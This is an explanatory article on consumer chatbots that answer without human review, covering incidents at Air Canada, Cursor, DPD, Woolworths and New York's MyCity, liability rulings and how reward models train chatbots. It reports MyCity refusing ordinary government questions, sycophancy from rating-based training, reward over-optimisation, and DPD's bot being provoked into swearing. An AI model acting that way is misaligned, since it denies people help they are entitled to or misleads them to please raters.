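# Consumer chatbots that answer without human review, and how human ratings shape what they say

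## What it means for a chatbot to answer consumers without review

A consumer chatbot is a computer program that converses with members of the public in ordinary language. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which people use for anything from recipes to tax problems. Others belong to a bank, shop or airline and deal with that company's customers. Most reply within seconds, and nobody at the company reads the reply before the user does. Human review mostly happens at other times, when people judge sample replies during training, test the chatbot before release, or read transcripts afterwards. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether these checks are enough.

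### Scripted and generative chatbots

Banks and shops used scripted chatbots for years before adopting language models. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a review of American banking by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how these programs follow a decision tree or search the customer's message for keywords, then give a preset reply. A bank's chatbot might offer one button for checking a balance and another for making a payment. A customer whose problem fits neither may get the menu again or a link to the help pages. This can be exasperating, but because every reply is written in advance, the bank can have a lawyer review everything the chatbot could tell a customer.

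A generative chatbot composes each reply instead of choosing it from a list. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes in a string of words and gives a probability for every word that could come next. The chatbot adds one word, runs the calculation again on the longer string, and repeats this until the reply is complete. A company can steer the process by placing standing instructions before every question, or by attaching its returns policy for the model to draw on. But the company does not fix the wording in advance, so a reply may contain a sentence that nobody wrote or approved. When the model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination.

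A chatbot's answer can be a surprise without being false. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery firm DPD who couldn't trace a parcel asked its chatbot for a poem criticising the company, and it wrote one. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, recounts the case in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). The Australian hardware chain Bunnings had to tighten the controls on its assistant after it gave step-by-step instructions for replacing an extension-cord plug. According to the trade publication Inside Retail, that job is illegal for unlicensed customers in Queensland.

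Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, has produced both scripted and generated replies. Early in 2026, shoppers reported that Olive had started talking about its mother. Woolworths said in a statement carried by RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that a staff member had written those replies several years earlier to make Olive more personable. Inside Retail attributed them instead to a generative model going off topic. Gal thinks that anything resembling a birth date probably set off an old decision tree. He attributes Olive's pricing errors to the language model, which has no access to current prices unless someone connects it to a live database. Woolworths could delete the lines about the mother, but a price the model generates is not stored in a file, so correcting it means changing the data connection or the model itself.

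### Unsupervised deployment

Unsupervised deployment means letting a chatbot answer the public without a person approving each reply. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which means training a program to find patterns in unlabelled data. Whether people judged a model's answers during training is separate from whether anyone reviews its replies to customers, so a developer may train a model on many human judgements and then deploy it unsupervised.

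Scripted chatbots also send replies without human review, but a person decided the wording in advance, and it is the same for every customer. The dispute is therefore mainly about generative chatbots, which are spreading. Inside Retail reports that most Australian retailers still use scripted chatbots, while Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings have begun to roll out generative ones.

### One refund question and four chances to judge it

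Suppose a woman buys a kettle from an online shop and it stops heating after seven weeks. She asks in the shop's chat window whether she can have her money back. The shop gives customers thirty days to change their minds and has a separate procedure for faulty goods. A scripted chatbot might show her the thirty-day rule, which is accurate but doesn't cover faulty goods. This shop uses a generative chatbot, which runs on a model from an AI developer. It politely and clearly tells her that she can return any item within ninety days for a full refund, but the shop has no such policy.

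A person could have judged this output, or something like it, at four points. The earliest is training, which happens months before at a different company. The developer pays people, called raters, to score, compare or rewrite model replies, following written guidelines. These guidelines may be based on a behaviour specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Raters cannot score every practice reply, so the developer uses their ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would score a new reply. The developer then trains the chatbot towards replies with high predicted scores. A developer can also use an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's replies against criteria written in plain words rather than learned from past ratings. Some rater may well have marked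 down an invented refund policy in another conversation, but nobody at this stage has seen the kettle question or, probably, the shop's returns policy. The shop can run its own tests before launch.

The next stage is pre-send review. An employee reads the draft, notices that the ninety-day figure is wrong, corrects it and releases the reply. This is the only stage at which a person sees this particular reply in time to stop it, but the customer has to wait for the review.

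The shop can also set up escalation, which passes the conversation from the chatbot to a person. Inside Retail recommends requiring this for refunds, safety advice and large financial commitments. Under that rule, the woman would have reached a member of staff before the chatbot told her anything about ninety days. Without it, escalation depends on someone noticing a problem, and she has no reason to ask for a human because the reply gave her what she wanted.

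The last chance to catch a mistake is an audit, in which a person or a program checks replies, usually only a sample, after they have been sent. If the sample includes the kettle conversation, the auditor can correct the instructions and spare the next customer the same mistake, but the woman may already have posted the kettle back.

General assistants rely chiefly on training and audits, which overlap. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, and that Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models. The contractors summarise what the user was trying to do and then score several versions of the reply from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, an account of the same investigation. Like auditors, they read conversations that have already taken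 place, but OpenAI uses their scores to improve later replies. They might not have caught the kettle error, because the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes and manual safety checks are a separate operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Google's privacy notice for Gemini, quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, states that people review a subset of chats and assess whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful.

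Chatbots that can escalate a conversation to a person are mostly found in customer service, because a general assistant usually has no staff behind it to take over an essay or a question about a rash. Even in customer service, escalation is inconsistent. The CFPB has collected complaints from bank customers who got stuck in repetitive exchanges with a chatbot and could not reach a person.

How often people review chatbot replies before they are sent is harder to measure. In McKinsey's July 2024 survey for *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees review everything it creates before use. About as many said employees check a fifth of it or less. The question covered marketing images as well as chatbot replies, and respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to report full review. A law firm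 that checks every draft contract would count towards the 27%, so the figure does not show how many customer-facing chatbots have a person reviewing their replies. The big general assistants are used too heavily for people to review each reply before it is sent.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, up from one billion two months earlier, according to *OpenAI*, Kantrowitz's interview with Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product. Google's Gemini app has reached one billion users, the Associated Press reported in October in *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Meta gave a similar figure for its assistant in autumn 2025. These figures are not directly comparable because Google and Meta count monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, as the Polish broadcaster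 TVN24 notes in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

The best public count of messages is older. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's consumer plans handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, or about 30,000 a second, when the service had about 700 million weekly users. If today's users write as often as those did, the total is now well over four billion a day. It may be higher still, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

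About 73% of the messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* breaks down the topics:

- Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas, made up around 29% of use.
- Writing, which includes editing and translating the user's own text, made up 24%.
- Seeking information, a close substitute for web search, made up another 24%.

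Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, which is still about 50 million messages a day. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three topics still led in the summer of 2026 and that images and other media had risen to 7.8%. Fry told Kantrowitz that people now also ask about finance and health, and that ChatGPT runs a web search for these questions.

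Little of this resembles the kettle question, where a clerk could check the reply against the shop's policy. Practical guidance is by definition advice fitted to one person, so a reviewer would need to know a lot about that person to tell a good answer from a poor one.

At thirty seconds per reply, reviewing the traffic of June 2025 would have required about 2.7 million people working eight-hour shifts. Banks and shops handle far fewer conversations, but they generally installed chatbots to save on staff and to answer immediately at any hour. The CFPB cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per customer interaction compared with human agents. Having a person read each reply would add back some of that cost and delay the answer.

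Privacy is another reason not to have people review conversations. Many people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, and Cox's investigation found that contractors still see personal details that OpenAI tries to remove beforehand. Chatterji and colleagues had language models sort the messages for their study so that no researcher read any.

### What the dispute is about

People disagree about how far, and for which kinds of question, judging samples at other times can replace having a person read the reply itself. Four views are common. One is that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers and should therefore have people review it, at least where money, safety or legal rights are at stake. Another is that good ratings in training, together with thorough testing, make it unnecessary to read each reply. Critics of ratings object that people tend to give high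 scores to what pleases them, so training on ratings produces sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Others would give most of the judging to AI judges, which can get through far more text than people can, and have humans write the criteria and check the results. Someone may hold more than one of these views, for example by distrusting ratings but also thinking that paying people to review every reply is a waste of money.

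Much of the argument over human review depends on three empirical questions. Can developers and companies forecast failures before release, or do the serious ones show up only in use? Do raters judge well, given that they often see a reply without knowing the user or the facts? Do people who read live conversations catch problems that tests, ratings and AI judges miss? The shop has little need of a clerk if a week of testing would reliably have turned up the ninety-day refund, but the case for review is much stronger if only a person reading the actual conversation would have noticed it. The shop would then have to decide which conversations a person should read.

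## The case for human review of what chatbots tell customers

The woman with the broken kettle could not have known that the ninety-day refund didn't exist, because the shop's own chat window told her about it in the same firm wording it would use for a true answer. People who want companies to review what their chatbots say begin their argument with customers in her position.

Generative models sometimes produce false statements, and their fluent wording makes the errors hard to notice. Customers reasonably believe what they read in a company's own channel. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, that trust stems from the company's decisions about where the chatbot appears, how prominently company branding surrounds it, which subjects customers are invited to ask about, and what account data the chatbot can access. A chatbot that addresses a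 logged-in customer by name and gives a payment deadline invites more reliance than one that looks up office hours. Companies can also foresee the errors. Woolworths warns customers that its chatbot, Olive, may make mistakes, as Gal notes in the Mint version of his article. A company therefore ought to check what its chatbot says, restrict what it can say, or take responsibility for what it has said.

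Consumer regulators accept most of the case for human review. According to Inside Retail, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) warned in 2025 that companies may face enforcement action and significant penalties when AI-generated replies mislead consumers. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) listed inaccurate answers and failures to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge as recurring risks. In an essay summarised in Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a company that uses AI to write its summaries should be liable for inaccuracies, just as it would be if it had hired people to write them. The regulators and both writers want companies to be responsible for what their chatbots say, which is a more modest demand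 than having a person read every reply.

### A wrong fare rule at Air Canada

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto at full fare, applied for the discount and emailed the airline through the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

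British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, heard the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, under which a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He answered that a chatbot is just part of the website. The airline also pointed to the page with the correct rule,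 but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page over the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

That sum is small next to the wages of anyone employed to read the chatbot's replies, so a company might well prefer to leave its chatbot alone and pay for the occasional mistake. But compensation goes only to customers who discover the mistake and pursue a claim. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for more than a year. A shopper whom a chatbot wrongly tells that she has no right to a refund will probably drop the matter, and nobody will record the error. Stopping the reply before it reached her would prevent a loss for which she would probably never claim compensation.

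The Air Canada case probably wasn't an AI hallucination, though people often cite it as an early one, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) does. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. An employee may have written the incorrect rule that the chatbot gave. The ruling is good evidence that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but it doesn't show how generative chatbots behave.

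### An invented policy, a provoked chatbot and some old scripts

The support chatbot for Cursor, a coding assistant from the American start-up Anysphere, invented a policy. In April 2025, Cursor began logging customers out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to support, and the chatbot replied under the name "Sam" that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a core security policy, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. The customer posted the reply on Hacker News and Reddit, where it spread quickly among developers. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions.

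Cursor co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use several machines. He added that the company had changed its software to make sessions more secure and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts (reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*). Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that the change did cause the logouts, and that Cursor refunded the customer and started labelling AI replies in its email support. Cursor kept AI as what Truell called the "first filter" for support emails.

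Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get DPD's chatbot to put him through to a member of staff. Bored and annoyed, he began asking it for other things, Fortune (2024) reports. Gal writes that he requested a poem criticizing the company, but by Beauchamp's own account, in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, he asked for one about a chatbot that couldn't do anything, and the program wrote about DPD unprompted. It also swore when he asked it to. More than a million people saw his post within a day. DPD switched off the AI part of the service and, in a statement printed by JOE, blamed an error after a system update the day before. The statement also said that the AI had worked successfully for a number of years.

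Woolworths' trouble with Olive in February 2026 also became public through customers' posts on Reddit and X. One exchange, quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, supports the supermarket's explanation that the family stories were old scripts. Olive said its uncle was born in a certain year, called him one of the first fuel cells, and then asked for the customer's postcode. This reads like a joke inserted into a form. Mediaweek also reports that the version of Olive that Woolworths was building with Google had not yet launched, but Inside Retail says the upgrade had already happened, so it is unclear how much of Olive was generative at the time.

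Olive's wrong prices, which people found in further testing after the first posts, were more serious than its talk of a mother. When Gal asked what a particular product cost, Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees. The ACCC was already taking Woolworths to court over allegedly misleading discounts.

### New York's advice to businesses

A city government's chatbot failed worse than any of these. In autumn 2023, New York launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners find out which rules applied to them. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when journalists from The Markup and its partner THE CITY tried it, the chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

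The chatbot gave different answers to the same question. The Markup (2024) describes asking it whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers. It once answered correctly that they did, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz then asked and got the right answer. The correct rule was available on the city's own website.

The city also had warning. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had brought up the Air Canada case on a panel about the tool and said "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). After the reporters published their findings, the city left the chatbot running and strengthened its disclaimers, telling users to double-check the information and not to treat it as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible"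 and objected to the release of unproven software without oversight, according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at about half a million dollars and said cutting it would save money. A member of his transition team had read the newsrooms' reporting. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February.

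### Which remedy would have worked

The incidents have different causes, and the remedies do not work equally well against all of them.

| Incident | Apparent cause | Pre-send review | Narrower set of answers | Better data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's fare rule | Wrong policy, probably scripted | Yes, if the reviewer opened the policy page | Only if the approved answer was correct | Yes, if chatbot and page shared one text |
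| Cursor's device limit | Invented policy | Probably | Yes | Partly, as staff had not yet traced the fault |
| DPD's poem and swearing | Provocation, after a faulty update | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olive's mother | Leftover script | Yes, but not on the phone | Yes, if someone had weeded the list | No |
| Olive's prices | Missing or stale data | Only if the reviewer looked up the price | Yes, by not quoting prices | Yes |
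| MyCity's legal advice | Misstated rules, some missing facts | Yes, with a reviewer who knew the law | Partly | Partly |

The table's good results for pre-send review are based on a reviewer who knows the right answer or looks it up. Someone skimming for rudeness would have stopped the DPD poem but passed the Air Canada fare rule, which was polite and plausible. Olive made some of its remarks in phone calls, where nobody can approve a sentence before the customer hears it. An employee wrote the lines about Olive's mother and presumably thought them charming, but nobody went back to check them later.

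Human review would have been easiest at Cursor. Sam replied by email, so an hour's delay would have done little harm, and a support employee could have asked a colleague whether the one-device rule existed. MyCity also had few enough questions for human review. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) records just over 2,200 in July and August 2025, or about 36 a day. One well-informed official could have read every draft, though a shopkeeper asking at midnight would have had to wait until morning. ChatGPT handles too many messages for people to review them all, but volume is a weak objection here.

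New York instead narrowed what its chatbot would answer, and as a result it turned away questions it should have answered. When asked about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, it replied that it only knew about New York City government topics, although all three are such topics. In the city's own analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23 about government services, including one about who the mayor was. Small changes in wording also affected its answers. The auditors got no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". They point out that this could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

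DPD needed none of the three. Beauchamp wanted a person, and escalation would have ended the conversation before the poem.

### What courts and regulators expect

Courts have continued to treat a machine's words as the company's own. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, and Heaton notes that none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links to check. According to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), the court rejected this argument because a summary makes sense on its own and carries no sign that it might be unreliable.

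The Munich ruling goes further than the Canadian one in two respects. Air Canada had misdescribed its own fares, which it could easily have checked, whereas Google was answering questions on any subject. The publishers were also third parties harmed by Google's answer, rather than users who had relied on it. If other courts follow, the makers of general assistants will face claims from people who have never used them, over replies too numerous for anyone to read before they are sent.

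Lawyers elsewhere expect courts to take a similar approach. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, predicts that courts will at first place the risk on the companies that use AI, especially in disputes with consumers, and that cases will be harder when one firm builds the tool and another deploys it. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts may well adopt the Canadian reasoning, although no reported case there has tested it.

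In Australia, general consumer law already covers a chatbot that denies a shopper a remedy or promises too much. American financial regulators have described the risks more specifically but have not set a standard for review. FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers, flagged hallucinations in its 2026 oversight report and warned firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may go beyond what the user intended, PYMNTS reports. The CFPB's 2023 report expressly created no new obligations, the Mondaq analysis notes, but a chatbot's answers can still break older banking rules.

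Regulation E requires a bank to start a set procedure once a customer gives proper notice of an error in an electronic transfer. Suppose a customer types "That transfer was not mine" and the chatbot answers with courteous and accurate advice about passwords. If the message counts as notice and never reaches the disputes team, the bank may have broken the rule even though the chatbot said nothing false. A reviewer checking only for false statements would approve the reply. Preventing this failure requires reading the customer's message and sending it to the right department. Regulation Z, which covers credit billing errors, generally requires written notice at a designated address within 60 days. A chat message may not meet that requirement, so a chatbot that tells the customer a dispute is open could cause her to miss the deadline.

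How much care is "reasonable" remains unsettled. In an email to fellow academic lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the Canadian ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had not explained what care it took. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, suggests on his blog that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. He expects later cases to depend on such evidence. If courts accept it, a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly would have a defence even if nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers.

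Sookman also cites older rulings that held companies responsible for what their computers did. In one, an American court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. That argument fits a scripted chatbot better than a generative one, since nobody at Anysphere programmed Sam to announce a device limit.

It is also unsettled whether disclaimers protect companies. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether a customer who knows that AI makes mistakes can reasonably rely on it. The Munich court dismissed that argument, and according to the Mondaq analysis, a general warning probably won't count for much when the chatbot sits inside an official app, answers without qualification and makes staff hard to reach. It is also unclear whether the developer of the underlying model owes anything to a customer with whom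 it has no contract. Neither the Canadian nor the German ruling depended on whether a person had read the text before it appeared. Companies that would rather pay for insurance than review answers can now do so. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London introduced cover in May 2025 for claims arising from AI products that underperform.

### How often the answers are wrong

The main reply to these arguments is that a handful of embarrassing conversations cannot show how often chatbots fail. A company needs to know the prevalence of a given failure, meaning the share of real replies that show it. A chatbot that annoys one customer in a million may be doing better than the call centre it replaced.

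Human staff make mistakes too. When Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, an employee quoted the bereavement fare, but nothing in the evidence suggests that the employee mentioned the rule against claiming it afterwards. The ACCC has pursued businesses that misrepresented customers' refund rights in frontline dealings. Even the tribunal's decision contains two addition errors. The ticket prices and taxes it lists give a difference of $670.88, so Moffatt received $20 too little.

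MyCity is one of the few customer-facing chatbots with a published error rate, though the city and its auditors disagreed about the figure. The technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy. The Comptroller's auditors found that the office had divided by the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions people asked, which was larger. Using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%, so roughly one question in ten did not get an accurate answer. The office had also left out replies that it classed as having "room for improvement".

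The measure of user dissatisfaction depended even more on the method. In July and August, 70 people pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the auditors calculated that 50 of them (71%) were unhappy. The office preferred to divide complaints by all replies, which gave about 2% but treated everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. The auditors' figure could overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people may be more likely to press a button.

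General assistants have been tested on news in a much larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and handling of opinion.

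They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. That widely quoted figure covers more than false answers. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes giving no source or citing one that doesn't support the claim. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the others were all below 25%. Significant accuracy problems, the nearest equivalent to a wrong refund policy, affected 20% of answers.

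How often the assistants went wrong depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A shop's returns policy is more like the World Cup question, since it has one correct answer that rarely changes, while prices are more like the fast-moving stories that caused trouble. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions.

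These rates come from products that developers have since replaced, and they were already falling. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue dropped from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 still got results close to the international ones. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news. The 45% figure is best read as a record of how free assistants performed in mid-2025, judged by journalists with a stake in how others use their work. Separate BBC research found that just over a third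 of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, which supports the claim that people rely on what they read.

Neither study gave the same questions to human staff. The Comptroller did not test the city's telephone operators, and the broadcasters did not have colleagues answer the 30 questions for other journalists to mark. People make mistakes too, but without such a comparison, that reply doesn't settle whether a chatbot is better or worse than the clerk it replaces.

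A chatbot and a human clerk would not be equally risky even if they made errors at the same rate. A clerk who misremembers the voucher rule misleads only the people that clerk serves, and a colleague nearby may overhear the mistake. The MyCity chatbot gave the same wrong answer to ten people in a row, and it would have given it to landlords all over the city at once. A single correction can fix the chatbot's answer for everyone, provided that somebody notices the error.

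## The case that ratings and testing can replace reading each reply

One correction can change what a chatbot tells everyone. AI developers conclude from this that a reviewer who reads every message would mostly be repeating work, as long as people judge a sample of replies well and training carries their judgement over to the millions of replies nobody sampled. Tests before launch and a gradual release are meant to catch what training misses.

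OpenAI set out this view in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), when ChatGPT was less than three months old. The company explains that it cannot predict everything users will type, so it doesn't write instructions for every case. It gives reviewers guidelines on a few categories, such as illegal requests and controversial topics, and they rate possible replies to a range of example questions. The model then generalises from those ratings when it answers the public. OpenAI compares the process to training a dog, though it admits the analogy is imperfect.

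Cost is also part of the argument. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that having people supervise a model on every task it performs would be prohibitively expensive.

This kind of training might have taught the kettle shop's chatbot habits such as answering only from the returns policy the shop attached and admitting when the policy doesn't cover a question, but it could not have taught the policy itself. The developers' case depends on such habits carrying over to conversations nobody rated.

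### From guidelines to a reward model

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it uses a reward model to stand in for the raters. It begins with written guidelines, and OpenAI planned from the start to use its Model Spec for this purpose. Much of the difficulty in writing guidelines is settling conflicts between them. Under the Model Spec, for example, a model should be warm but should not lie, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that politeness is fine but white lies are not. A rater applying that rule would mark down a reply that praised a bad poem.

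People then write example replies that follow the guidelines. The developer takes a model that has so far only learned to predict text and trains it to make these replies more probable, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns the general manner of a good answer. But good examples take a long time to write, and they don't show what would have made a reply worse.

Comparing replies is quicker. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. This gives the developer a preference pair, which is two replies and a record of which one the rater preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine replies at a time. Each ranking gave a comparison for every possible pair, so nine replies gave 36 comparisons.

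The developer uses these pairs to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Raters never supply that number, since they only choose between replies. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from its original form, in which every item has a hidden strength, p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives the version that AI developers use:

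P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probability.

Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair it calculates a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

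loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the training data included two replies to a question like the one about the kettle. Reply A explains that the attached policy only covers changes of mind and refers the customer to the team for faulty goods. Reply B promises a refund within ninety days. The reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, and from that gap of 1 it predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores in the other direction about 2.7 times as strongly. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen.

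Those scores are only as good as the comparisons behind them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats the Bradley-Terry formula as a local approximation. The score reflects whatever the raters responded to in the replies they saw, and the data don't determine it outside that range. The textbook also warns that if every rejected reply is obviously bad, a model may learn when to refuse or how to format an answer without learning anything subtle about truthfulness. If the better reply is polite and correct and the worse one is rude and wrong, for example, the model could learn only politeness. To discourage invented refund policies, a developer needs pairs in which the worse reply is fluent, friendly and false, and raters who can recognize that it is false.

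### From scores to replies

The simplest way to use a reward model is rejection sampling. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a set threshold. Fine-tuning the chatbot on the kept replies makes it more likely to write similar ones, and people don't need to read any of the replies.

Reinforcement learning applies the scores more directly. The chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Repeating this over thousands of prompts can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the replies falls. By then the chatbot has drifted towards kinds of reply that the raters never compared, so the reward model's scores for them are unreliable.

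Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the reply / its probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how heavily drift counts against a reply. If β is 0.1, a reply that scores 1.2 but has become a hundred times more likely than it was under the starting model gets a penalty of 0.46, which leaves 0.74. A reply that scores 1.0 and is exactly as likely as before has no penalty, so it ranks higher. A higher β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting behaviour and gives the reward model less influence.

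### InstructGPT

Researchers had already used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and later to improve summaries. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to the full range of tasks customers gave a language model. They started from GPT-3, which could continue text fluently but often failed to follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

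OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test that included spotting harmful or sensitive content. These raters wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts and ranked replies to about 33,000. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's test page, and raters wrote some of the others. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the replies in place of the raters.

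When raters compared the largest models, they preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included worked examples, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The extra training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

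On tasks where the reply should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of replies and InstructGPT in 21%. A shop's chatbot that answers from an attached returns policy is doing much the same kind of task, so ratings can apparently cut invented policies by about half. One reply in five would still be far too many for a shop, though this was a model from early 2022. Other gains were smaller. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request, and it did no better on two tests of bias.

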